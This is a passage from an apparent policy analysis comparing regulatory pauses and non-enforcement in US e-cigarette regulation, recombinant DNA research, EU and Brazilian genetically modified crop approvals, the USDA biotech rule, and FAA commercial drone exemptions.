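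The cause of the decline is just as hard to determine. Between 2019 and 2024, Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21, an outbreak of lung injuries frightened users, and the pandemic closed schools. The survey itself changed from paper to screens in 2019, and in 2021 some students answered from home, so the CDC warned against comparing that year with earlier ones. In 2024, 5.9 percent of students in the surveyed grades, or 1.63 million, were using e-cigarettes, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court backs FDA in flavored e-cigarette denials* (2025).

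Selective enforcement also affected which products students used. In early 2020 the FDA prioritized enforcement against flavored cartridges, which students preferred at the time. Student use of flavored disposable e-cigarettes then rose. By 2025, 66.3 percent of students who vaped mostly used disposables and 12 percent used cartridges or pods.

### Refusals in court

The FDA has refused more than 1.2 million flavored products, mostly for lack of evidence that the flavored version helped smokers more than a tobacco-flavored one would. Two makers of flavored liquids argued that the agency had changed its demands after they applied. On April 2, 2025, in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion*, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument, finding the refusals consistent enough with the guidance applicants had received. It sent one question, about the FDA's failure to consider the companies' marketing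 plans, back to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Reason's *The Supreme Court Blesses the FDA's Rejection of Flavored Nicotine Vapes* described the ruling as approving a de facto ban on flavors other than tobacco and menthol. The ruling helps any new regulator that has to work out its standard while deciding its first applications.

In August 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) found a different fault and threw out refusals that it had suspended during the litigation. According to Keller and Heckman, a law firm that acted for the companies, the court regarded the FDA's test as in effect a binding rule, because staff had to refuse any flavored product without the comparative evidence. The FDA had never put the test out for public comment. In the same month the Ninth Circuit upheld a refusal of fruit- and candy-flavored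 vapes on other arguments, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Upholds FDA Ban For Flavored And 'Zero-Nicotine' Vapes* (2026).

### Non-enforcement returns in 2026

By early May 2026, the FDA had authorized 45 e-cigarette products, including the first fruit flavors, and described them as the only ones companies could lawfully sell. ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026) reported in June that an agency memo had found the fruit flavors not significantly better than tobacco ones. The FDA authorized the JUUL2 in August.

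Many other products remain on sale. In the same month as the fruit-flavor decision, the FDA issued *Enforcement Priorities for Certain New Tobacco Products Marketed Without Premarket Authorization* (2026). The agency acknowledged that unauthorized products are illegal but promised generally not to prioritize action against some of them. A product qualifies if its application has passed the FDA's initial checks and is awaiting a decision. For flavors other than tobacco, the application must also contain the data needed to judge the product's effect on public health. The FDA said it lacked the resources to pursue every unauthorized product, and planned to publish a list of those it would generally not prioritize.

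The new policy requires more of companies than the 2017 extension, which let them sell for years without applying. But it has no end date, and it covers products launched after it as well as those already on the market. It protects only applications filed since November 4, 2021, so those filed by the court's 2020 deadline do not qualify. The FDA again skipped public comment. Some of the officials responsible for enforcement learned of the policy the night before publication, according to AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026).

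In July 2026 several of the groups that won in 2019 sued again in the Maryland federal court, as Reuters' *US FDA sued for allowing unauthorized vaping products* (2026) reported. In their complaint, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and others (2026) argue that the FDA gave no meaningful reason for the policy and ignored its earlier finding that flavors drive teenage use. The 2019 decision supports their argument about public comment, but the FDA can answer that it now ranks violations by importance, which is closer to what *Chaney* protects.

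Companies are also divided. Law360's *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit* reports that the maker of Naked 100, a flavored liquid, has asked to defend the policy because its products could be forced off the shelves without it. Subsidiaries of the cigarette companies Altria and R.J. Reynolds are challenging the authorization rule. They complain that reviews running years past the legal deadline hold back their products while illegal Chinese ones flood the market, according to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*.

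## Genetic engineering: pauses in research, in Europe and in Brazil

American e-cigarette makers kept selling under a ban that the FDA did not enforce. With genetic engineering, scientists, governments and judges have more often stopped the activity until there were rules. Biologists deferred some experiments for seven months in 1974 and 1975. The European Union (EU) approved no new genetically modified crop between late 1998 and May 2004. In Brazil, a court blocked a modified soybean from 1998, but farmers planted it anyway.

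### The experiments that biologists put off in 1974

In 1973 two California biologists, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, showed that researchers could join a gene from one organism to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on, and grow the result in bacteria. Biologists call the joined molecule recombinant DNA. The usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, so people feared that an escaped bacterium could spread a tumor-virus gene or resistance to an antibiotic. Most of the researchers were biochemists, who had less experience than microbiologists in handling dangerous microbes, as *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* points out.

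*Asilomar Across the Atlantic* traces concern about gene splicing to a 1971 summer school in Sicily. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, lectured there on joining DNA from a monkey tumor virus to DNA from a bacterial virus, and about eighty people discussed the hazards until midnight. On July 26, 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that they did not already carry, and linking the DNA of animal viruses to plasmids. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the signers said that joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids should "not be undertaken lightly", but did not ask anyone to stop. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to write guidelines, and called an international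 meeting for the following February.

The pause had no legal force, but it held partly because researchers gave up little by observing it. Only a handful of laboratories could do the experiments, nobody had a product to sell, and researchers could continue any work outside the two categories. Boyer and Cohen, who knew the method best and so had the most to gain from ignoring the request, signed the letter. Many of the Americans affected depended on NIH grants, and anyone who went ahead would have had to publish the results to colleagues who had waited. Everyone also knew roughly when the pause would end. *Trust in Science*, which compares the 1974 ban with later calls for a ban on editing human embryos, credits its success to containment and doubts that the same strategy would work for embryos. But no system of containment had been agreed during the seven months of the pause, so containment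 better explains what came afterward.

About 140 people, mostly biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. Working groups on plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of higher organisms had drafted assessments of the hazards. Participants agreed that researchers should build containment into the design of an experiment and match it as closely as possible to the estimated risk. They sorted experiments into risk classes, each with its own laboratory precautions, and so lifted the pause on most experiments. They kept a few off limits, including the cloning of genes for potent toxins.

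NIH told its grantees to follow the Asilomar statement while it wrote its own guidelines, which took another sixteen months. The scientists had therefore replaced a short prohibition with conditional permission well before the regulator was ready.

### What the NIH guidelines allowed, and for how long

The NIH guidelines of June 1976 set four levels of laboratory containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory with good safety practices, to P4, a sealed suite of the kind used for the deadliest viruses. Researchers also had to put riskier genes into bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. NIH certified the first such strain in late 1976, so some permitted experiments had to wait months longer. The guidelines also prohibited several kinds of work, including releasing modified organisms into the environment and growing them in volumes above ten liters. They bound NIH-funded researchers,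 and companies followed them voluntarily.

Compliance became harder once researchers were competing to be first. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the clones and started again with an approved plasmid, and the Senate later held a hearing on the matter.

By then the evidence was pointing toward lower risk. Specialists at a 1977 workshop concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not accidentally become a germ that causes epidemics. NIH scientists then put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that this was a poor way to infect them with the virus. In December 1978 NIH relaxed the guidelines and, as *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts, moved the burden of proof to those who wanted special precautions.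 A revision in January 1980 let researchers do most work in the standard strain at the lowest containment level. According to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, the work of the NIH's recombinant DNA committee was in some ways winding down by 1982 because laboratory research had proved generally safe.

NIH made the first large relaxation of its strict rules two and a half years after issuing them. That was quick by the standards of permit law, partly because the rules were conditions on grants, which the NIH director could revise without Congress, and partly because each precaution rested on a guess about risk that an experiment could test.

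### Europe stops deciding

The EU had a permit law for genetically modified organisms from 1990. A company applied to the authorities of one member country, which assessed the product and sent a favorable opinion to the other members. If any of them objected, the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafted a decision for a committee of national officials to vote on. A draft that failed there went to the national ministers, and if they did not act within three months, the Commission had to adopt it. The EU had approved 18 products under this law by October 1998.

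The remedy worked only if the Commission put a draft to the vote. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labeling modified products and tracing them through the food chain. The Commission knew it had no majority, so it stopped moving applications forward. No EU body formally adopted the freeze, which Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe as a political decision by the members to approve nothing more until they had agreed on a stricter system. Because nobody could sell a new modified crop without a permit, a refusal to decide had the same effect as a ban. Products approved before the freeze remained legal across the EU, though six countries banned some of them at home.

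The new rules took effect in stages. A stricter approval law applied from October 2002, and companies with pending applications had to add information to meet it. From April 2004, food with more than 0.9 percent modified content in any ingredient needed a label, and firms had to pass written records of modified ingredients along the supply chain. In May 2004 the EU approved an insect-resistant sweet corn for import as food. The ministers had deadlocked again, so the Commission adopted the decision alone, under the power it had not used for five years.

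### What the WTO panel held about undue delay

The United States, Canada and Argentina, which all export modified crops, had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). According to the American Society of International Law's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, they dated the freeze from October 1998, the month of the last approval. The EU replied that there was no moratorium. In its report of September 29, 2006, the WTO panel found that there had been one from June 1999 to August 2003, when the panel was set up.

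The case turned on the WTO's agreement on food safety and plant health (the SPS Agreement), which requires governments to complete approval procedures "without undue delay". The panel took this to mean an unjustifiable loss of time, so the reason for a delay mattered more than its length. It did not accept waiting for labeling and tracing rules as a justification. A government that thinks its permit law is inadequate can still refuse an application, or approve it with conditions, on the evidence it has. The panel did not rule out every moratorium, and the Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, from a think tank critical of modified crops, stresses that one could be justifiable in some circumstances. The obvious example would be new evidence of a hazard that officials need time to assess.

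The complainants lost most of their other arguments. They argued that the freeze lacked a scientific basis, since the SPS Agreement requires governments to base food and plant-health measures on a risk assessment. The panel rejected this because the EU had made only a procedural decision to delay, according to a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations collection of environmental law. The EU had not refused any product, so it had no refusal to justify scientifically. Six countries had formally banned approved products, and the panel found that none of their nine bans rested on a proper risk assessment. Under this reading, a government that stops making decisions without announcing it faces a lighter test than one that openly refuses or bans a product.

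The panel found undue delay in applications for 24 of the 27 products at issue, according to the Global Farmer Network's *Decision on EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules Based System*, which supported the complaint. The panel did not rule on whether the products were safe. *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*, from the EU's research news service, CORDIS, adds that the EU kept its right to assess risks before approving seeds. The exporters also won a finding on the general freeze, but the panel made no recommendation about it because the EU had by then approved a relevant product. The freeze had ended more than two years before the report came out.

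### Smuggled soy in Brazil

Brazil's 1995 biosafety law required modified crops to get clearance from a national commission of experts. In 1998 the commission cleared Roundup Ready, a soybean from the American company Monsanto that survives glyphosate, the weedkiller Monsanto sells as Roundup. A farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds, which saves money and labor. A consumer group sued because the government had not required an environmental impact study, and a federal court suspended the approval. The case then went through several rounds in court, and some news reports date the ban to 1999 and others to 2000.

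Argentina, which shares a long border with Brazil's southernmost state, Rio Grande do Sul, had allowed the same soybean since 1996. By 1997, before Brazil had approved anything, farmers in the state had started buying smuggled seed, saving part of each harvest and planting it again. They called it "Maradona soy", after the Argentine footballer. The court's injunction did not stop them. Schnepf (2003), in *Genetically Engineered Soybeans*, a report for the US Congress, described commercial use as illegal "despite apparent widespread planting".

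Nobody measured how widespread modified soy was, and the estimates come from people with different interests. The seed producers' association of Rio Grande do Sul, APASSUL, told the news agency IPS that 70 percent of the state's soy came from smuggled seed. Its members sold legal seed and were losing customers, which gave them a reason to guess high. Another IPS report also put the modified share of the state's 2003 harvest at 70 percent, perhaps from the same source. GMWatch's *Brazil lifts ban on modified seeds*, a news report that the campaign group reposted, cites unnamed experts who put the national share at 17 percent. Just Food's *Brazil government lifts ban on GM crops*, from the trade press, puts it at "as much as 30%".

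| Area | Crop | Estimated modified share | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Grande do Sul | Planted 2002 | 70% | Seed producers' association, in IPS |
| Rio Grande do Sul | Harvested 2003 | 70% | Not stated, in IPS |
| Brazil | 2002–03 season | 17% | Unnamed experts, in GMWatch |
| Brazil | 2003 | Up to 30% | Not stated, in Just Food |

The state figure can be used to check the national estimates. Brazil harvested about 52 million metric tons of soy that season, including about 9.6 million in Rio Grande do Sul. If 70 percent of the state's crop was modified, that was 6.7 million tons, or 13 percent of the national harvest. The 17 percent estimate would require another 2 million tons of modified soy from the rest of the country, which is easy to believe, since farmers in Paraná and Mato Grosso do Sul were also planting smuggled seed. The 30 percent estimate would require nearly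 9 million, or about a fifth of the soy grown outside Rio Grande do Sul, which seems high.

By early 2003 farmers had millions of tons of illegal soy ready for sale, but the law forbade selling it. In March the federal government issued a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect at once and lapses unless Congress confirms it, exempting the 2003 harvest from the biosafety law. *Transgenic Sustainable Provisional Measure*, an analysis by the Brazilian law firm Machado Meyer, attributes the exemption to the risk of important losses. Farmers had until the end of January 2004 to sell the crop and then had to destroy what was left.

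The government had presented the first measure as a way of dealing with one harvest, but growers still had modified seed in their barns and planting time was coming. GMWatch's *Brazil court overturns GM soy ruling* (2003) reports that an appeals judge lifted the ban on Monsanto's soybean in August and that the tribunal restored it in September, after an appeal by Greenpeace and other campaigners. Later that month Vice-President José Alencar, standing in for President Lula, hesitated for three days and then signed a second measure, which let farmers plant for the 2003–04 season. IPS reported that Alencar recognized that the measure contradicted Brazilian legislation. Farmers had to sign a declaration and could use only seed they had saved themselves. A third measure covered the next season.

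Firms that had obeyed the ban lost the most. The APASSUL leader told IPS that legal seed producers had hoped to keep 19 percent of the local soy market and were now losing all of it. Monsanto, which had waited for permission, had earned nothing on the smuggled seed and wanted legalization partly to collect payment for it. Paraná state tried to keep the ban in place by itself, passing a law to keep its territory and its port, Paranaguá, free of modified crops until 2006. State agents tested soy trucks at the border and sent back those that failed, and more than 1,000 trucks were soon waiting, according to GMWatch's *Brazil battle over biotech soy threatens top export*. Brazil's Supreme Court later struck the law down.

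The trucks at Paraná's border are also evidence that enforcement was technically possible, since a roadside test could detect the soy. The federal government rarely enforced its ban, and by the time it took notice, enforcement would have destroyed the income of most soy growers in a large farming state. Farmers could break the ban easily, as many American drone operators later broke theirs, and such a ban gets harder to enforce with each season that the government neglects it.

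In March 2005 a new biosafety law gave the expert commission final authority on safety and authorized seed companies to produce and sell glyphosate-tolerant soy. The legal gap had lasted almost seven years. Within a decade, more than 90 percent of Brazil's soy was genetically modified.

### The American rule that a judge removed

A gap can also open long after a regulator is ready, if a court removes its rules. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has regulated modified plants since 1987 through its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). The original rule covered a modified organism if it contained DNA from a plant pest (an organism that harms plants) or if APHIS had reason to think it was a plant pest itself. Many modified plants met this test because engineers often used a plant-infecting bacterium to carry genes into them. Developers needed a permit to move or field-test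 such a plant, though in simpler cases they only had to notify APHIS. To sell the plant freely, they had to petition APHIS and show that the plant posed no plant-pest risk.

APHIS announced in 2004 that it would revisit the rule, and it finished in May 2020. The replacement, known as SECURE, exempted plants that conventional breeding could have produced. Developers could decide for themselves that a plant qualified or ask APHIS for written confirmation. Other plants went through a quicker review of plausible risks. The Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) reports that APHIS averaged about 41 days on certain reviews. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, complained that most modified plants would now receive no oversight.

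On December 2, 2024, Judge James Donato of the federal district court in Northern California struck down APHIS's rule on genetically engineered plants in a case brought by the National Family Farm Coalition and others. APHIS had believed for over a decade that it should use its power over noxious weeds as well as plant pests, and had identified specific concerns that called for doing so. The final rule did not use the noxious weed power and did not mention those concerns. Hess reports in *New court ruling overturns USDA rule on genetic engineering in plants* that Donato also faulted the exemptions for plants that conventional breeding could produce.

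Donato's order revived the rule as it had stood in 2019, but only from 6:18 p.m. that day onward. APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations* confirms that earlier review responses, written confirmations and active permits remain valid. This is a legacy exemption, though a court created it rather than a legislature. Two companies with near-identical edited plants can now have different duties because one asked for its letter in November 2024 and the other in January 2025. The APHIS list does not include developers who had judged their own plants exempt and never asked for a letter. Some of them were unaffected, because an edited plant with no pest DNA usually falls outside the old rule too, but others had to ask APHIS about their plants.

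APHIS reopened after only a moderate delay because it still had its old procedures to copy. *BRS Stakeholder Meeting* (2026), an APHIS presentation from February 2026, counts 17 days from the ruling to the announcement that permits would restart, 52 for notifications and 87 for petitions. According to the agency's web page, the processes themselves restarted on January 8, February 7 and March 3, 2025, which was 37, 67 and 91 days after the ruling. Until then, a developer without an active permit could not lawfully start a field trial, and a trial that has to start in spring can miss a whole season if it is delayed by a month or two.

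APHIS has since applied the revived rule faster than it used to. In the 2025 fiscal year it answered 69 inquiries from developers asking whether the rule covered their organism, taking 28 days on average, compared with a historic average of 190. It received 11 petitions and requests to extend earlier decisions, and completed one, for an orchid, within the legal limit of 180 days. Its biotechnology staff has meanwhile fallen from 81 to 62.

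USDA intends to change the old rule, which requires it to consider a petition for every new insertion of a gene, even when it has already cleared the same gene in the same crop. In May 2026 USDA asked the public, in its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), whether it should continue to treat modified organisms differently. In June APHIS sent the White House a draft rule for review, as Chemical Facility Security News reported in *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026). The draft would exempt products that USDA had already cleared and plants and microbes that the EPA regulates. APHIS plans to issue it as an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has considered public comments. This would be quick, but it could give opponents an extra argument in court.

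Until the new rule takes effect, companies have to use the old one. *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that on November 9, 2026, APHIS invited comments on a petition from the seed company Pioneer for a corn that makes its own insecticide. The EPA regulates pesticides that plants produce, so the draft rule would exempt this kind of crop.

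### Trust gained and products delayed

Supporters of pauses say that pauses build the public trust a new technology needs, while opponents say that they only delay useful products. Recombinant DNA is the supporters' best case. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, alarmed by a planned Harvard laboratory, stopped the riskier experiments in the city and appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse and a heating-oil dealer but no molecular biologists. After months of hearings the board accepted the NIH guidelines with a few additions, and the council let the work go ahead in early 1977. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA that year and passed none. In 1983 the NIH committee agreed to take on the harder question of the first attempts to put genes into human patients. It seems unlikely that officials would have given that job to a committee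 that had lost the public's confidence.

Even this case includes evidence against the claim. The 1974 letter and the arguments that followed also spread the alarm that the guidelines then had to calm. *Tinkering with genes and embryos* finds that, because of the political difficulties, scientists tended to stop discussing plans for future research in public. If the calm depended on this, some of the trust came from people hearing less about the research.

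The pause and the guidelines delayed products only slightly. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to fly to a military laboratory in England, because the guidelines required a P4 suite and the team had no access to one at home. Its rivals at Genentech and the City of Hope hospital built the gene from chemicals, which the guidelines treated more leniently, and succeeded first that year. The FDA approved the resulting insulin in 1982, eight years after the letter, but the pause and the guidelines can account for only a small part of that time.

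In Europe, the case that the freeze built public trust is weak. A 2010 survey for the European Commission, six years after approvals resumed, found that opponents of modified food outnumbered supporters by nearly three to one. In 2015 the EU let member states ban the growing of approved crops, and 17 of the 28 did so for their whole territory. European farmers grow only one modified crop, an insect-resistant corn that the EU approved in 1998, before the freeze. Defenders of the freeze can reply that there would have been no approvals without the labeling rules, and the EU has since cleared dozens of modified crops for import, mostly as animal feed. Opinion might also have been worse without the freeze, which surveys cannot test.

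Europe's delay is easier to document. American corn exporters estimated that they lost around $300 million a year in sales, though they had an interest in a high figure. No health benefit has appeared to offset those losses. A 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that modified crops were riskier to human health than conventional ones. European governments could not have known this in 1999, but they did not use the delay to find out. They spent it on labels and paperwork, which met a demand for choice but could not show whether the crops were safe.

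Brazil's ban delayed lawful sales, official monitoring and payment to the company that had developed the seed, but it did not delay planting by farmers who were willing to break the law. This was the worst result for anyone worried about the soybean's environmental effects, because the court had blocked the approval for lack of an impact study and farmers then grew millions of tons without one.

In June 2026 the EU adopted a regulation that streamlines approvals for gene-edited plants (Davies 2026, *EU passes gene editing regulation*, in the farm news service Agri-Pulse). Seed companies called it a breakthrough. It is unknown whether shoppers will accept the plants, and the older modified crops, which have been labeled for two decades, give little reason for confidence.

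## Commercial drones in the United States: banned unless exempted

The American ban on commercial drone flights came from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whereas Brazil's ban on modified soy came from a court. The FAA announced the ban in a two-page policy notice in February 2007, and it lasted until a general rule took effect in August 2016. During the ban's last two years, businesses could apply for individual exemptions, and the FAA granted thousands of them.

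### One machine under two sets of rules

The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* (2007) permitted no drone flight "without specific authority" and listed three ways to get it. Public bodies such as the military could apply for a certificate covering particular flights. Hobbyists could rely on a 1981 circular that advised them to keep model aircraft below 400 feet and away from schools and hospitals. A business needed an airworthiness certificate, as it would for a passenger plane. The FAA gave these to drones only as experimental aircraft, and had issued five. Operators could use experimental aircraft for research, market surveys and crew training but not for paid work, so a company that wanted to sell aerial photographs had no certificate it could apply for.

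The FAA knew that some businesses were already flying under the hobby circular, and it told them in the notice that the circular did not cover them. Private pilots had also been pressing the agency to keep unregulated drones out of their airspace, according to *UAVs must straighten up and fly right, FAA says* (2007), from AOPA, the pilots' own association. Under the policy, a farmer could fly a model plane over a field for fun but needed a certificate to use the same plane to look for crop disease.

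The distinction had some logic, since businesses have more reason than hobbyists to fly often and over crowded places. But the danger of a particular flight depends on the drone's weight, its altitude, the people below and the pilot's skill, not on whether the pilot is paid. The FAA could have set limits on those factors instead. It said in the notice that it was studying a separate category for small, slow drones that stay within the operator's sight. A rule of that kind took effect nine years later.

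### The Pirker case

On October 17, 2011, Raphael Pirker, a Swiss drone pilot, flew a Ritewing Zephyr around the University of Virginia to film the campus for a paying client. The FAA alleged that he flew it at heights from 10 to 1,500 feet, through a tunnel with moving vehicles, close to an active heliport and straight at a person on a sidewalk, who had to get out of the way. In June 2013 it ordered him to pay $10,000, its first fine for reckless drone flying. The FAA charged him under an old rule against careless or reckless operation of an aircraft, and did not charge him with flying for money.

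Pirker appealed to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears challenges to FAA penalties. In March 2014 one of its judges, Patrick Geraghty, threw out the fine. He reasoned that the FAA had always treated model aircraft as a separate class, and that otherwise the flight rules would cover paper planes and balsa gliders. According to Mondaq's legal analysis, *Administrator v. Pirker*, he also rejected the FAA's policy that only unpaid flights counted as model flying, and found that no enforceable rule had governed Pirker's flight. For the next eight months, businesses that wanted to ignore the ban could cite his decision.

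The full NTSB board reversed the decision in November 2014, holding in *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014) that an aircraft is any device used for flight, with or without a pilot on board, so the rule against reckless flying applied. The board sent the case back for a hearing on whether Pirker had been reckless, and did not decide whether payment made any legal difference. Pirker settled in January 2015 for $1,100 and admitted nothing (AIN, *Pirker, FAA Settle Penalty for Alleged Unsafe Drone Operation*, 2015), so the best-known test of the commercial ban ended without a ruling on it.

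The board read "aircraft" to include hobbyists' models too. It observed that the FAA could choose not to charge model flyers, and it took the 1981 circular to imply this. Hobby flying had therefore depended on a kind of non-enforcement, and businesses were asking for the same treatment.

### Section 333 of the 2012 Act

By the time the FAA fined Pirker, Congress had already passed the *FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012*, which barred the agency from writing rules for model aircraft flown strictly for fun under a national organization's safety guidelines. For commercial drones, the act gave the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent, a year to send Congress a plan for bringing them into shared airspace, and then 18 months to publish a final rule for those under 55 pounds. That put the deadline at about August 2014. The FAA published a proposal in February 2015 and the final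 rule in June 2016, about 22 months late. California took even longer to write its rules for driverless cars.

Section 333 of the Act required the Secretary of Transportation to determine within 180 days whether some drones could fly safely before the rules were ready, based on their size, weight, speed and place of operation. If so, the Secretary had to set requirements for flying them. The Secretary could also waive the requirement for an airworthiness certificate, which was the main obstacle for businesses. The 180 days ended in August 2012, but the FAA did not grant the first exemptions until September 25, 2014. Congress had set no penalty for missing either deadline.

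Because section 333 refers to types of aircraft, the FAA could arguably have published one set of conditions for a whole class of drones, such as those under five pounds that stay below 200 feet. Instead, it took petitions from individual companies under its existing procedure for exemptions from flight rules. Several people who commented on the first petition asked for a broad rule, and the FAA replied that it was writing one. The existing procedure was ready to use, and a general permit issued without public comment might have failed in court, as the FDA's e-cigarette extension later did. But the existing procedure required FAA staff to read every petition.

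### What Astraeus Aerial had to file

Astraeus Aerial, which films for movies and television, applied on May 27, 2014, to fly an eight-rotor camera drone on closed film sets. It applied through a law firm and a consultant, John McGraw, a former deputy director of the FAA service that oversees flight standards.

Astraeus asked for exemptions from the airworthiness rules and fourteen other sections of the flight regulations, most of which are written for aircraft with a pilot on board. One section requires some aircraft to display the word "experimental" near the entrance to the cabin, but the drone had no cabin. Another requires enough fuel to fly for 30 minutes beyond the destination, which would have cut the drone's flights to about ten minutes. Astraeus also supplied two operating manuals, which the FAA kept confidential.

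The FAA published a summary of the petition in June and received 86 comments, 50 in favor and 22 against. It asked Astraeus for more information in August and approved the petition in September, four months after filing. It refused permission to fly at night because the company had not supplied enough evidence that the crew could see the drone and avoid obstacles. The FAA's *Grant of Exemption* (2014) attached 35 conditions, 20 of which Astraeus had proposed itself.

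| Subject | What Astraeus had to do |
|---|---|
| Pilot's license | Use a pilot with at least a private license for crewed aircraft and a medical certificate |
| Drone experience | Use a pilot with 25 hours and 200 flights on rotor drones, at least ten hours on a similar type and five on the same model |
| Observer | Have a second person watch the drone and stay in speaking contact with the pilot |
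| Flight limits | Fly by day, within the pilot's sight, no higher than 400 feet and for no more than 30 minutes |
| Bystanders | Keep anyone not involved in the filming 500 feet away |
| Airspace | Get a separate certificate from the FAA's air traffic staff, written approval for controlled airspace around busier airports, and the agreement of any smaller airport within five nautical miles |
| Notice | Arrange a warning to other pilots 48 to 72 hours ahead, and send the local FAA office a plan three days ahead |
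| Equipment | Fly only the model named in the exemption, and petition again to use another |

The pilot's license was the most disputed condition. The airline pilots' union wanted a commercial license, as for any other paid flying. Astraeus argued that very few commercial pilots could also fly a film drone. The FAA required only a private license, after finding that the knowledge required for the two licenses covered the same fundamentals. It could not drop the license requirement altogether because, as it explained in a later grant, a statute requires anyone who pilots an aircraft to hold a pilot's certificate, and section 333 gave the agency no power to waive that. Camera operators who were already skilled with drones therefore had to learn to fly a crewed aircraft or hire someone who could.

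AIN's *Unmanned Aircraft Exemption Requests Now Exceed 50* (2014) reports that McGraw called film "probably the easiest industry to approve" because studios already control who is on a set. The first exemptions were therefore a poor test of how the FAA would handle drones over farms or city streets.

### From six exemptions to more than five thousand

The FAA approved five other film companies on the same day as Astraeus. Petitions then arrived much faster than the agency could decide them. The April figure in the table is Aviation Week's March total plus the 166 approvals that Nowak (2015) counted in April in *FAA Streamlines Section 333 Exemption Process For Commercial UAS Operations*. The August figure comes from an FAA announcement in AviationPros' *It's (a) Grand! FAA Passes 1,000 UAS Section 333* (2015), and the last figure comes from the FAA's *Section 333 Authorizations Granted*.

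| Date | Exemptions granted so far | Petitions waiting | Pace since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 25, 2014 | 6 | About 34 | – |
| Late March 2015 | 69 | 771 | About 10 a month |
| Late April 2015 | About 235 | Hundreds | 166 in under a month |
| August 4, 2015 | 1,008 | Not stated | About 230 a month |
| Complete list | 5,541 | – | – |

The FAA granted 30 exemptions in March 2015, more than in any earlier month. At that rate, it would have needed more than two years to clear the petitions already waiting.

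The FAA then simplified the process. Until March 2015, an exemption holder also had to apply for a certificate for each block of airspace, which could take 60 days. From March 23, the FAA gave every holder a blanket certificate to fly at or below 200 feet anywhere in the country, except in restricted areas, in major cities and within two to five nautical miles of an airport or heliport. It also began to accept a sport or recreational pilot's license, and a driver's license in place of the medical certificate.

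In April the FAA began issuing summary grants. If a petition was, in the words of one such grant, "similar in all material respects" to one the FAA had already approved, staff relied on the earlier analysis instead of writing a new one. Most petitions were for either filming or aerial data collection, so a few full analyses could serve for hundreds of applicants. According to sUAS News' *The Federal Aviation Authority makes changes to 333 operations* (2016), new exemptions from about May 2015 also covered any aircraft on a shared approved list, so operators no longer had to petition again for each new model.

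The FAA could have done some of this sooner. Its web page on section 333 shows that it wrote a full analysis for Astraeus in September 2014 and approved the other five film companies by summary grant. It did not adopt summary grants as a general method for another six months, while the backlog grew from a few dozen petitions to 771. It may have wanted to examine other uses first, given that by late March power companies and other utilities held slightly more exemptions than filmmakers did.

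By the summer of 2015 the exemption was close to a general permit. Applicants who accepted the standard conditions could expect an exemption, but they still had to write a petition and wait. Most April approvals went to people who had applied in late 2014 or at the start of 2015.

### What the general rule made unnecessary

The final rule, known as Part 107, took effect on August 29, 2016. A business that flies a drone under 55 pounds within sight, no higher than 400 feet and away from controlled airspace now needs no exemption, airworthiness certificate, operating manual, observer or advance notice. The pilot needs a new remote pilot certificate, which requires a written test on airspace and safety but no time in a cockpit.

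The FAA had signaled most of this 18 months earlier in its proposal, *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (February 2015). It concluded that small drones did not need airworthiness certificates and proposed a separate certificate for their operators. It had granted only 39 exemptions by then, so it could not have learned much from them. Until the rule took effect, it still required exemption holders to have a license for crewed aircraft, because it could not create a different certificate without a regulation. The exemptions let thousands of businesses fly earlier than they otherwise could, but contributed little to the design of the rule.

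Some flights still needed individual permission, either an authorization to enter controlled airspace or a waiver of certain limits in the rule. Data Privacy and Security Insider, a legal blog, reported early on that the FAA had approved 36 waivers and rejected 71, and had approved 81 airspace authorizations and rejected 854. The FAA published guidance for applicants at the same time, which suggests that many applications were poor. Heavier drones also stayed outside Part 107. Their operators use a provision similar to section 333, which Congress replaced in 2018.

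### Illegal flights, testing abroad and accidents

The FAA expected exemptions to reduce illegal flying, because a company with legal access would have an advantage over rivals without it. McGraw thought many firms broke the ban because they did not know about it, and that insurers would now press them to comply. Both ideas are plausible, but neither the FAA nor McGraw gave figures to support them.

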